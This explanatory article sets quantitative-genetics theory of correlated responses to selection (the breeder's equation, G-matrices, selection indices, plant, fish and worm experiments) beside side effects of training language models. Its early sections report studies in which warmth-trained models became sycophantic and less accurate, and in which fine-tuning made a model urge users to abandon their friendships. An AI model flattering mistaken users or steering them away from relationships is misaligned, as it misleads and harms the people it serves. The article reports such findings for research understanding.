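# Correlated responses when training selects for several dispositions at once

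## What is a correlated response, and what counts as a disposition in a model?

When breeders choose parent animals or plants for one trait, other traits usually change too. Charles Darwin noted in 1859 that pigeons with short beaks also have small feet, so breeding for short beaks will probably produce small feet as well. Geneticists call such a side effect a correlated response. Developers who train language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, see side effects that look similar.

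Between 1964 and 2004, American breeders selected Holstein cows for milk, and the yearly yield per cow rose by 79 percent, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days over the same period, although nobody had selected for poor fertility.

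Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models to answer in a warmer, more empathetic tone. The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average across four sets of factual questions. They were also more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. When the user stated a false belief, the gap in error rates grew to 11 points.

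A trait is any measured characteristic of an organism or a model. A disposition is a behavioral trait, meaning a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as honesty or power-seeking. The direct response is the change in the trait that selection or training targets (milk yield in the cows, warmth in the models). A correlated response is a change that the same selection or training causes in a trait it does not target.

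Showing that selection caused a change, as that definition requires, takes a control. Cows in 2004 also lived on different farms and ate different feed than cows in 1964. The University of Minnesota had kept one line of Holsteins without selection since 1964, next to a selected line under the same management, and in the unselected line neither milk yield nor fertility changed. Comparing the language models with their original versions is not enough, because any further training can disturb a model. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. Error rates in the cold models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than in the originals, so the training process alone does not explain the damage.

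It is not settled, though, that fertility in the cows fell as a correlated response to selection for milk. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* mentions a long debate over whether fertility fell because genes that increase milk production reduce it or because breeders neglected it, and the correlations between milk and fertility were close to zero in the herd it studied. The Minnesota line is evidence against neglect as the whole explanation, since nobody selected it for fertility either and its fertility did not decline.

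### Variance, covariance and correlation

Three quantities describe how traits vary and how they vary together. The example below uses invented scores, from 0 to 100, for warmth and sycophancy in five models.

| Model | Warmth | Distance from mean | Sycophancy | Distance from mean | Product of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −20 | 20 | −10 | 200 |
| B | 50 | −10 | 25 | −5 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 40 | +10 | 0 |
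| D | 70 | +10 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 80 | +20 | 35 | +5 | 100 |
| Mean | 60 | | 30 | | 70 |

The variance of a trait is the average squared distance from its mean: 200 for warmth and 50 for sycophancy. The covariance of two traits is the average product of their distances, here 70. It is positive when models above average on one trait tend to be above average on the other, and negative when they tend to be below. Its size depends on the units, so one divides it by the square root of the product of the two variances to get the correlation, r:

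r = 70 / √(200 × 50) = 0.70

A correlation always lies between −1 and 1. Statisticians who estimate variances from a sample divide by n − 1 instead of n, but this doesn't change r. Many studies of language models report Spearman's ρ, which is the same calculation done on ranks instead of scores. Here it is also 0.70.

Dividing the covariance by the variance of warmth gives 70/200 = 0.35, so among these five models an extra 10 points of warmth go with 3.5 extra points of sycophancy on average. This figure describes differences among the models and should not be read as a forecast of what warmth training would do. If all five models had scored 0 on sycophancy, its variance would be zero and the correlation would be undefined, even though later training might still make the models sycophantic.

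Geneticists do the same calculation on the inherited part of each trait and collect the results in a table called the G-matrix. In dairy cattle, milk yield has a genetic correlation of about 0.9 with protein yield and about −0.3 with fat percentage.

### Where a model's dispositions come from

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Billions of numbers, called parameters, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters so that the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. That text contains flattery, candor, spite and patience, and the pretrained model can continue text of any of these kinds. Later training makes some of these ways of answering much more likely than others.

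Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers. The training program computes a loss, which is large when the model gives the example answer a low probability, and then the gradient of that loss: a list of how much the loss would rise if each parameter rose slightly. One update moves every parameter a small step the other way:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The update makes the example answer slightly more probable. It can also cause a correlated response, because the same parameters produce both a kind reply to a sad message and the reply to a medical question. The probabilities of medical answers shift too, and the loss doesn't measure by how much.

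In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of learning from example answers. A grader gives each answer a number called the reward, and the update makes higher-scoring answers more probable. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 80, 60, 60 and 40, the update makes the first more probable and the last less probable, and leaves the probabilities of the other two about the same.

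Both methods can work with little data. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) used 50 example answers per disposition for SFT. Its GRPO runs lasted at most 15 steps, each with eight answers to each of ten prompts. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) replaced 5 percent of an ordinary RL data mix with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (openness to human correction).

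### How researchers score a disposition

A disposition differs from a capability in that it can be too strong as well as too weak for a task, whereas more capability helps or at worst makes no difference. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, but a reckless model would choose the $500 gamble and a timid one the certain $10, even if both could calculate the averages.

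A model's description of itself is a poor guide to its behavior. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behavior in recorded work sessions. Self-reported extraversion correlated at only 0.07 with an energetic working style. The paper also sets a useful standard for what counts as a trait. A feature of behavior must be stable across runs of the same task, differences between models must persist across tasks, and enough of the variation must lie between models rather than between runs of the same model. Of 318 candidate features, 79 met this standard.

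Most studies therefore score behavior by giving the model test prompts, having a second model judge the answers, and averaging the scores. Hunter and colleagues wrote at least 100 test questions for each of 24 dispositions. The judge decides whether each answer provides any evidence about the disposition. The program discards answers that don't, and the judge rates the rest from 0 to 100. Before averaging, the researchers stretch the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 95 to 99 counts more than eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 54. Other teams report the share of answers that show the behavior.

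Such scores depend on the judge's accuracy. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had people rate 50 conversations that a judge model had scored, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84. But the people and the judge often gave different reasons for their scores. Their agreement on which faults an answer had shown was 0.11, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

A judge can also create a correlation by itself. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, penalties for sycophancy and for untruthfulness correlated at 0.40. One judge gave both scores in a single call, and 94 percent of the truthfulness scores were at the bottom of the scale, so the paper does not treat the result as an independently verified loss of accuracy. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that any average also depends on the mix of test situations. For example,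 a model that flatters only sad users will look honest on a test with few sad users.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Honesty and corrigibility go together in language models" can mean three different things.

A correlation between two dispositions can mean that models that score high on one tend to score high on the other. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 37 behaviors and found that 95 percent of the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.54. These correlations are across models, so they are not direct evidence about training.

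It can also mean that training a model on one disposition changes its score on the other. This measured change is called spillover, and the only way to find it is to train (or prompt) a model and score it before and after, as the warmth experiment did.

A correlation between two behaviors can also mean that one mechanism inside the model produces both. Researchers test this by interfering with the model's internal activity. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to that activity while the model writes. Steering against sycophantic agreement left sycophantic praise nearly unchanged, and vice versa. Although both behaviors are called sycophancy, they appear to have separate mechanisms in the models tested.

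A common cause can make two dispositions correlate across models without any spillover between them. Suppose models D and E in the invented table come from companies that train hard for user ratings, using one dataset that teaches warmth and another that teaches flattery. Warmth and sycophancy would then correlate at 0.70, but training model A on the warmth data alone might not change its sycophancy, and the forecast of 3.5 points per 10 would be wrong.

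Petrova and Burden warn that their correlations may only reflect one such common cause, developers training for many goals in similar ways. General capability is another candidate. It correlated at 0.72 with their overall alignment score, and *Safetywashing* (2024) had already found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with it. Release date is a third. In Zhao and colleagues' data, newer models more often state a plan before acting (r = 0.42) and less often write as if working alongside the reader, with words like "we" and "please" (r = −0.68). Even if only release date linked these two habits, they would correlate at about 0.42 × −0.68 = −0.29.

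Training can change one score without changing another, even when the two correlate across models. TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, is among the benchmarks that track general capability. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models for warmth, errors on TruthfulQA rose by 8.4 points, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, held steady in four of the five models. A forecast based on the correlation would have been wrong, although this is not a case of spillover from one test to the other, since the training targeted neither.

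A weak correlation across models also does not rule out a correlated response to training. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.107 between alignment tests across OpenAI's own models. Training on a small amount of beneficial-trait data nevertheless improved results on 44 of 53 tests that the data had not been built around, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. They trained fifteen traits together, which makes broad gains easier to get than training on one would.

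Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, give a cleaner case. They trained a model on documents about a fictitious character, Ducky, who explains science in the style of a rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. In tests, neither this model nor one that had not seen the documents ever discouraged friendships. They then gave both models the same fine-tuning on duck-style science explanations, and only the model that had seen the documents began urging users to give up their friends. Comparing the two models' friendship scores before that fine-tuning could not have revealed the link.

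Correlations between dispositions in another population, such as people, are also an unreliable guide to how training will change a model. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable, but when Hunter and colleagues used SFT to make models more cooperative, the models became less agreeable and complied more often with harmful requests.

Spillover does not prove a shared mechanism. Hunter and colleagues concede that their example answers never express one disposition alone. A text written to show cooperation also conveys some tone, confidence and deference, and the model may learn those too. Geneticists face the same ambiguity. One gene may affect both milk and fertility, which they call pleiotropy, or two separate genes may sit close together on a chromosome and pass to the calf together. The herd changes in the same way in either case, but breeders can eventually separate the traits if the genes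 are separate.

This raises two practical questions for developers. The first is whether they can predict, before training, which other dispositions will change and by how much. The hardest cases include emergent misalignment, where training on something as narrow as insecure code makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. The second is how far the side effects limit what developers can achieve when training for several goals at once, such as warmth, accuracy and caution. Holstein breeders faced both questions and began to select for fertility alongside milk in 2003. They could weigh the two traits against each other because genetics had an equation for correlated responses, built from the variances and covariances defined above.

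## How does the multivariate breeder's equation predict correlated responses?

The equation extends a simpler rule for one trait. Suppose a sheep breeder wants heavier fleeces and breeds only from the animals with the most wool. The selection differential, S, is the mean of these parents minus the mean of the whole flock. The response, R, is the mean of their offspring minus that same flock mean. The breeder's equation connects the two:

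R = h²S

Here h² is the heritability, which is the additive genetic variance of the trait divided by its total variance. A gene's additive effect is the part that adds to the trait regardless of which other genes the animal carries. The sum of these effects is the animal's breeding value, and a lamb's breeding value is on average the mean of its parents'. Lambs don't inherit the effects of good pasture, and a favorable combination of genes tends to break up in the next generation.

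Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, derives the univariate breeder's equation by plotting offspring against the average of their two parents, which gives a straight line with slope h². Parents 2 units above the mean therefore have offspring 2h² units above it, and averaging over all the selected pairs gives R = h²S.

The examples from here on use one invented flock of sheep. Trait 1 is fleece weight and trait 2 is body weight, each scaled to have a genetic variance of 1 and a total variance of 2, so each heritability is 0.5. If the breeder breeds only from the sheep with the heaviest fleeces, a little under a fifth of the flock, their mean fleece weight is 1.41 standard deviations, or S = 2 units, above the flock's mean. Fleeces in the next generation are then R = 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit heavier on average.

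Body weight changes too. Say that the two traits have a genetic covariance of 0.6 and that the environment adds another 0.2, for a total of 0.8. The selected sheep are then 0.8 units heavier than the flock. It is tempting to use the one-trait equation again and predict that their lambs will be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 units heavier. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, warns against this step, because what counts is the parents' breeding values for body weight, and their actual weight is a poor guide to those. Each extra unit of breeding value for fleece comes with 0.6 units of breeding value for body weight on average. The correct prediction is therefore:

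correlated response = (genetic covariance / genetic variance of the selected trait) × direct response = (0.6 / 1) × 1 = 0.6

If the whole covariance of 0.8 came from the environment, say because some sheep grazed better pasture, the selected parents would still be 0.8 units heavier, but their lambs would be no heavier than the flock average.

Selecting on a correlated trait can improve a trait more than selecting on it directly. In an exercise by Walsh, the growth rate of pine seedlings has a heritability of 0.5 in a greenhouse and 0.2 in the field, with a genetic correlation of 0.8. Selecting in the greenhouse improves growth in the field 1.26 times as much as equally strong selection in the field does. If the genetic correlation is 0.5, the ratio drops to 0.79, so selecting in the field is better.

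### Several traits under selection

When a breeder, or nature, selects on several traits at once, each trait has a direct response and also a correlated response to the selection on every other trait. The multivariate equation adds these up:

Δz = GP⁻¹S = Gβ

| Symbol | Meaning | In the flock, with selection on fleece only |
|---|---|---|
| S | selection differential of each trait | (2, 0.8) |
| P | variances and covariance of the traits as observed | variances 2 and 2, covariance 0.8 |
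| G | variances and covariance of the breeding values | variances 1 and 1, covariance 0.6 |
| β = P⁻¹S | selection gradient: direct force on each trait | (1, 0) |
| Δz = Gβ | change in each mean after one generation | (1, 0.6) |

P⁻¹ is the inverse of P, and multiplying S by it amounts to solving two equations for β₁ and β₂:

2 = 2β₁ + 0.8β₂

0.8 = 0.8β₁ + 2β₂

The solution is β = (1, 0). Although the selected sheep were heavier than average, the breeder put no direct pressure on body weight, because between two sheep with equal fleeces the heavier one had no better chance of selection. G then turns this pressure into a response:

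Δz₁ = 1 × β₁ + 0.6 × β₂

Δz₂ = 0.6 × β₁ + 1 × β₂

In each line, the term with the trait's own β is the direct response and the other term is the correlated response.

The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande published the equation in this form in 1979. In 1983 he and Stevan Arnold showed how to estimate β in wild populations, where no breeder decides which animals reproduce. Rogers (2023) gives a short version of the argument in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*. An animal's relative fitness is its reproductive success divided by the population average, and S equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. The values in β are the coefficients of a multiple regression of relative fitness on all the traits, so a biologist can estimate them by measuring animals and counting their surviving young. According to Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in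 natural populations*, the 1983 paper prompted many field studies that did so.

S and β can have opposite signs. Walsh gives an example with three traits, oil, protein and yield, in which the selected parents differ from the population by −10, +10 and +100. The one-trait equation predicts responses of −4.5, 2.7 and 35.3, while the multivariate equation predicts −13.6, 12.3 and 65.1. The one-trait equation therefore underpredicts the protein response by more than a factor of four. The gradient for protein is negative, which means selection acted against it, but protein still rose in both the selected parents and their offspring because of its correlations with oil and yield.

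### What the equation assumes

The equation assumes that gene effects are additive and that traits are approximately normally distributed. With normally distributed traits, the regression of breeding values on observed values is a straight line. If it were curved, the average slope could be wrong for the extreme animals that breeders select.

The equation also requires a G that applies to the generation under selection. Selection changes G, so the equation strictly holds for only one generation, though Walsh considers it generally valid over several. Some of this change happens quickly. In one of his examples, selection halves the variance among the parents for a trait with a total variance of 100 and a heritability of 0.5. The additive variance falls from 50 to 43.75 in one generation and to 41.8 in the next, even if no gene has become noticeably rarer, because selection creates correlations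 between genes whose effects partly cancel.

Over a longer time, G can change so much that a correlation reverses. When a breeder selects for high values of two traits together, some genes may raise both traits while others raise one and lower the other. Selection soon makes the favorable version of every gene in the first group universal, so these genes no longer contribute variance. The remaining variation comes from genes with opposite effects on the two traits, and the genetic correlation tends to become negative. If it does, selecting for either trait alone will lower the other. Such reversals are not inevitable. Arnold, Bürger and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding The Evolution And Stability Of The G-Matrix*, report that some structural features of G are often remarkably constant.

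The equation assumes that the analysis includes every genetically correlated trait under selection, and this assumption causes the most trouble outside the farm. In the flock, a researcher who had measured only body weight would find S = 0.8, conclude that selection favored heavy sheep, and predict a response of 0.4 instead of 0.6. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The 'algebra of evolution'*, found a more serious failure in superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds. About 40 percent of the young died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and heavier nestlings survived more often. Body mass was partly heritable, so the breeder's equation predicts that the birds will grow heavier over the generations. But in 26 years of data on 3,808 nestlings, those with genes for higher mass did not survive more often. The gradient was 0.108 when calculated from observed mass and −0.025, indistinguishable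 from zero, when calculated from breeding values. Mass and survival rose and fell together within and between years, which suggests that something else affected both. Hajduk and colleagues point out that breeders can meet the assumption more easily, since they decide which animals reproduce.

Another formula avoids the problem because it needs no list of other traits. It sets a trait's response equal to the genetic covariance between that trait and relative fitness. According to Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014), this formula can't distinguish direct from indirect selection, while Gβ can but is limited to the traits that someone has measured. Adding more traits to Gβ can create another problem, because extreme correlations between traits complicate the estimation of β (*Regression Analysis of Natural Selection*, 1987). If almost every sheep with a heavy fleece also had a heavy body,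 a regression could hardly separate the effects of the two.

### Directions with much and little genetic variance

The size of the flock's response depends strongly on the direction of selection. The table gives the response to four selection gradients at different genetic covariances, with both genetic variances still at 1.

| Selection gradient β | Covariance 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
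| (1, 0): fleece only | (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0.9) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1): both up | (1, 1) | (1.6, 1.6) | (1.9, 1.9) | (2, 2) |
| (1, −1): fleece up, body weight down | (1, −1) | (0.4, −0.4) | (0.1, −0.1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −covariance): fleece up, body weight unchanged | (1, 0) | (0.64, 0) | (0.19, 0) | (0, 0) |

At a covariance of 0.6, selecting for both traits produces four times the response of selecting for one and against the other, although the two gradients are equally large. Many sheep in this flock have genes for both a heavy fleece and a heavy body, and many have genes for neither, but few have genes for a heavy fleece and a light body, so a breeder selecting for that combination has little to select from.

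The eigenvectors of G are (1, 1) and (1, −1). G changes the length of a gradient in either of these directions without turning it. The eigenvalues, 1.6 and 0.4, are the factors by which the length changes, and they equal the genetic variance in those directions. G turns every other gradient toward the direction with more variance. When selection acts on fleece alone, the gradient lies along the fleece axis, but the response (1, 0.6) is 31 degrees away from it. At a covariance of 0.9, the angle is 42 degrees.

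The last row of the table shows how much holding body weight constant reduces the gain in fleece. To cancel the correlated response of 0.6, the breeder has to select against body weight with a strength of 0.6. This lowers the gain in fleece by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so 64 percent of the gain remains. At a covariance of 0.9, only 19 percent remains. With variances of 1, the remaining share is always 1 minus the squared genetic correlation, so the loss rises from small at moderate correlations to nearly total at high ones.

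The same geometry may have influenced how populations and species diverged. Schluter (1996), in *Adaptive Radiation Along Genetic Lines of Least Resistance*, measured five traits in 67 families of threespine sticklebacks from a Canadian lake. A single direction accounted for 71 percent of the genetic variance. Fish at one end had narrow mouths and many long gill rakers (comb-like structures in the gills), and fish at the other had wide mouths and few short ones. Stickleback populations in the region differ from each other in nearly the same direction. The angle between the two directions was 18 degrees, compared with 68 degrees for directions chosen at random. When Schluter added published data on finches, sparrows, flycatchers and mice, the average angle was 35 degrees. Species whose differences pointed away from the direction of greatest genetic variance had also diverged less.

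However, he could not show that genetics had steered the divergence. A lake with both plankton and bottom-dwelling prey favors two kinds of feeder. Such selection might shape both the genetic variation within a population and the later split into species. The directions of variation and divergence would then match without one causing the other.

### When a response is slow and when it is impossible

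A population with little variance in one direction can still reach an optimum there, given time. Phenotypic Evolution's *Evolution of Multiple Traits on a Stationary Adaptive Landscape* plots such paths for two traits, over 500 generations when the traits are uncorrelated and over 1,500 when their genetic correlation is 0.9. With the variances and selection strength used there, an uncorrelated population halves its distance from the optimum every 86 generations. At a correlation of 0.9, this takes 45 generations if both traits have to change in the same direction and 866 if they have to change in opposite directions. A population that has to make both kinds of change moves quickly along the line of least resistance, then slowly toward the optimum. Its path is curved, and a trait can move away from its own optimum before returning to it.

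The sheep breeder can also make up for a lack of variance by selecting harder. At a covariance of 0.6, gaining the full 1 unit in fleece with no change in body weight requires a selection gradient of (1.56, −0.94). The breeder would have to keep about the best 5 percent of the sheep on a suitable combined score, instead of almost a fifth. At a covariance of 0.9, no realistic selection could produce this gain in one generation, but about five generations of selection at the original strength would be enough.

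At a covariance of exactly 1, the genetic variance in the direction (1, −1) is zero. Selection cannot make fleeces heavier and bodies lighter at the same time until mutation or crossing with another flock adds new variation. Examining each trait separately would not reveal this constraint, because fleece and body weight each still have a genetic variance of 1.

Gaydos, Heckman and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Genetic Constraints*, use the term genetic constraint for directions in which G has an eigenvalue of zero. They add that small eigenvalues can matter as much in practice, because a population whose environment is changing may have too little variance to adapt in time. Zero and small eigenvalues are hard to tell apart from data because estimates of genetic correlations have very large sampling errors, as Walsh notes. A direction that appears to have almost no variance may be mostly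 noise.

### The selection index and the restricted index

Breeders usually want several things at once, and they know roughly what each is worth. A selection index gives every animal a single score:

I = b₁ × fleece weight + b₂ × body weight

Ranking the sheep by this score makes β proportional to the weights b, so the weights set the direction of β and the number of sheep kept sets its size.

Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa (2022), in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, review how to choose the weights, a problem that Smith solved for plants in 1936 and Hazel later for animals. The breeder first gives each trait an economic value, w. The goal is the highest total breeding value, with each trait counted at its economic value. The weights that achieve it are:

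b = P⁻¹Gw

The results below are for the example flock, with the same share of sheep kept each time.

| Sheep ranked by | Fleece weight | Body weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fleece weight alone | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Index in which only fleece has value | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Index in which both traits have equal value | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Restricted index with body weight held fixed | 0.68 | 0 |

The index in the second row gives body weight a positive weight (about a quarter of that on fleece), even though body weight has no economic value to this breeder. Heavy sheep tend to carry genes for heavy fleeces, so body weight provides some information about a sheep's breeding value for fleece. Using it raises the gain slightly and makes the side effect larger. Giving a trait no economic value means that changes in it don't count for or against the result, so selection on the index can still change the trait.

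Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa list two older methods. Breeders can improve one trait for some generations and then turn to the next, or they can set a separate minimum for each trait and cull every animal that fails one. Several comparisons found that the index produced a larger response under conditions such as normally distributed traits. Its weak point is its reliance on economic values, because there is no general method for setting them and they change over time and from place to place.

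A restricted index adds the condition that some trait must not change, an idea that *Evaluation criterion for response to selection with constraint* (2019) traces to Kempthorne and Nordskog. With two traits, this condition alone fixes the ratio of the weights at 1 to −0.6, the same as in the gradient that held body weight constant. The gain in fleece is 0.68 here, compared with 0.64 before, because this comparison keeps the share of sheep kept for breeding the same, while the earlier one kept the force on fleece the same.

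How much a restriction reduces total merit depends on what else the breeder wants. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection* (2021) compared a restricted index with the ordinary Smith–Hazel index in breeding programs for two traits. The ordinary index raised total merit by 13.5 percent more when the traits were negatively correlated and by 112.2 percent more when they were positively correlated. The sheep example shows the same pattern. If both traits are equally valuable, the ordinary index yields 1.91 units of total merit and the restricted index 0.68, so holding body weight fixed gives up a gain that would have come with almost no sacrifice in the other trait. If both covariances were negative instead, the figures would be 0.73 and 0.68. The restriction would make little difference because selection for each trait would already limit the gain in the other.

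Side effects can also build up over many rounds of selection. *Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices through stochastic simulations* (2026) simulated 30 years of breeding for more grain, less chalky grain and stable plant height. The Smith–Hazel index reduced chalkiness the most, to about −2.8 on the simulation's scale, but also produced the tallest plants, at about 6.0. Under the Pesek–Baker index, which uses breeders' desired gains instead of economic values, height ended at about 4.2 and yield was slightly higher. A third, empirical index limited height to about 3.1 but reduced chalkiness only to −1.7.

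### Large steps and the stability of a joint optimum

In the examples so far, the breeder has always wanted more of a trait or less of it. Often, though, a trait has a best value, and selection weakens as the population approaches it. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, proved that when generations are discrete, repeated selection is not guaranteed to bring two such traits to their best values under every covariance, because the population moves in steps and a step can be too long.

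For one trait the calculation is short. Let x be the distance of the mean from the optimum, p the genetic variance and a the curvature of the fitness peak, meaning how quickly the force of selection grows with distance. The gradient is then −ax, and the breeder's equation gives:

next x = x − pax = (1 − pa)x

If pa is below 1, the mean approaches the optimum steadily. If pa is between 1 and 2, the mean overshoots the optimum at each step but lands closer than before. At exactly 2 it alternates between two points forever, and above 2 each step takes it farther away.

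With several traits, the largest eigenvalue of G replaces p. Suppose the curvature is 1.5 for both fleece and body weight, and the flock begins with fleece 1 unit above its optimum and body weight at its optimum. The table lists the distances from the optimum.

| Generation | Covariance 0 | Covariance 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.5, −0.9) |
| 2 | (0.25, 0) | (1.06, 0.90) |
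| 3 | (−0.13, 0) | (−1.34, −1.40) |

Without the covariance, fleece overshoots but settles down, and body weight never moves. With it, the first correction to fleece also moves body weight off its optimum, the next correction overshoots in both traits, and the swings grow. The variances and the selection are the same in both columns, but the covariance raises the largest eigenvalue of G from 1 to 1.6, above the limit of 2/1.5 = 1.33 at this curvature. Ridenhour's general condition is that no eigenvalue of G exceeds 2/L, where L is the greatest rate at which the gradient changes near the peak. As long as this condition holds, G can change from generation to generation without making the optimum unstable.

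Long steps can also carry a population to a different optimum. Ridenhour gives an example with two fitness peaks separated by a valley. With small genetic variance, the population slightly overshoots the nearer peak and then converges on it. With about four times as much variance in one trait, the first step crosses the valley and the population settles on the other peak. If the variance in one direction shrinks fast enough, however, the steps become so short that the population never reaches the optimum. In one example, a trait stops halfway to its optimum even though its variance never reaches zero.

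Overshooting is probably uncommon in animals and plants. Ridenhour shows that it cannot happen in the standard model, where fitness follows a normal curve around the optimum, when G and P are constant. For one trait, the population then covers less than the fraction h² of the remaining distance in each generation. With the flock's total variances, an equal curvature in both traits could not exceed 0.36 in this model, about a quarter of the value in the table. Overshooting matters more in practice in evolutionary optimization, where programmers breed candidate solutions on a computer and set the variance themselves. The step size in gradient descent has the same kind of limit.

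## How well has the equation predicted selection experiments on animals and plants?

Selection experiments test the equation directly. Researchers estimate G, measure the selection they apply, and compare the predicted and observed changes. According to Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues (2020), in *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics*, the equation convincingly predicts the response of a single selected trait over a few generations. It also predicts at least the direction of correlated responses, but its results are inconsistent when selection acts on several traits at once.

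### Predicted and observed change

Selecting plants for one trait readily changes others. In *Artificial selection for flower size in Brassica rapa reveals moderate heritability*, Van Etten (2025) selected a fast-growing relative of cabbage for flower diameter. After four generations, flower diameter differed by 90 percent between the lines, and flowering time, seed set and biomass had also changed.

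Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, tested whether the equation can predict such changes in the same species. They measured 16 traits: plant height, three flower dimensions and the amounts of 12 scent compounds. In each of three generations, they bred from the ten tallest plants in one line, the ten shortest in another and ten random plants in a control line. They estimated G from the control line. All the other traits were positively correlated with height, so the equation predicted larger, more fragrant flowers in the tall line and smaller, less fragrant ones in the short line.

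Height changed in the predicted direction in both the tall and short lines, but by less than predicted. Most scents also changed in the predicted direction, though about half of the predictions for scent were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The predictions for flower size were wrong. Flower size hardly changed in the tall line and increased in the short line.

Zu and colleagues suspect a trade-off that the positive correlation had hidden. Some plants take up more resources than others and can grow both a tall stem and large flowers, which makes the two traits correlate positively across the population. But a plant that puts more of a given supply into its stem has less left for flowers. The experiment had only one line selected in each direction, with ten parents per generation, so chance may also have contributed.

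In a companion experiment, bumblebees or hoverflies selected the plants for nine generations. Each insect could visit up to three plants in a cage, and plants that produced more seeds contributed more offspring to the next generation. Zu and colleagues estimated β from the plants' traits and seed counts and took G from the control line of the height experiment. With bumblebees, height and nine of the 12 scents changed about as much as predicted, but the equation overestimated the change in flower size. Three of these scents increased despite having a negative β because they were correlated with height and other traits that the bees favored, so the increase was not evidence that bumblebees like these scents.

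The predictions for hoverflies mostly failed. Only one scent changed in the predicted direction by an amount distinguishable from zero, and flower size changed in the opposite direction. Hoverflies exerted only weak selection, and the plants in their cages evolved to fertilize themselves much more often. Self-fertilization reduces genetic variation, so the G from the other experiment may no longer have applied.

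Because Zu and colleagues measured β while the experiments ran, they tested whether G correctly predicts the response to known selection, not whether the outcome could have been forecast at the start. Mallard, Afonso and Teotónio (2023), in *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, came closer to a forecast. They kept three populations of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* for 50 generations, raising the salt concentration a little in each of the first 35 and then holding it at about 12 times the original level. They measured body size and six traits describing how often a worm switches between moving forward, moving backward and staying still. They predicted each trait's response from its genetic covariance with fertility in high salt, using only the ancestral population. This formula does not require a list of the other traits under selection.

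In all three populations, the seven traits taken together changed in a direction close to the predicted one. But Mallard and colleagues could confidently predict only one of the seven individually, the rate of switching from stillness to backward movement, partly because the three populations differed from each other. They could not predict the size of the change in any trait. On average, the total change after 50 generations was 3.5 times the change predicted for one generation. It would have been 50 times if selection and G had stayed constant, but the salt was at its full level only for the last 15 generations.

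Predicting the direction was also easier than it sounds, because a single direction contained 76 percent of the ancestors' genetic variance. Most selection gradients would therefore have moved the worms roughly along it, one way or the other. By the published values, that direction was only about 15 degrees from the main direction in which the populations changed. The prediction also depended on the environment, since the predicted and observed directions did not match when the researchers measured the same traits in low salt.

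The equation failed most clearly in the fish experiment by Le Rouzic and colleagues. For six generations they bred medaka, small fish from Japan, for body length at 75 days of age, using only fish that had matured by then. One line descended from the longest fish, one from the shortest and a control line from fish chosen at random. They recorded the parents of nearly all 5,285 fish and estimated G from the control line and the generations before the lines split. In these fish, length had a heritability of 0.30 and a genetic correlation of 0.87 with early maturity. The table compares the selected lines with the control.

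| Trait and line | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Length, Large line | longer | about 1 mm (6 percent) longer, less than predicted |
| Length, Small line | shorter | no difference |
| Maturity, Large line | earlier | later |
| Maturity, Small line | later | earlier |

The breeding scheme also selected directly on maturity, and the measured gradients favored later maturity in the Large line and earlier maturity in the Small line. The equation predicted that the correlated response to selection on length would outweigh the effect of this direct selection. Instead, maturity changed in the direction of its own gradient in both lines, so a forecast that ignored the genetic correlation would have got the direction right.

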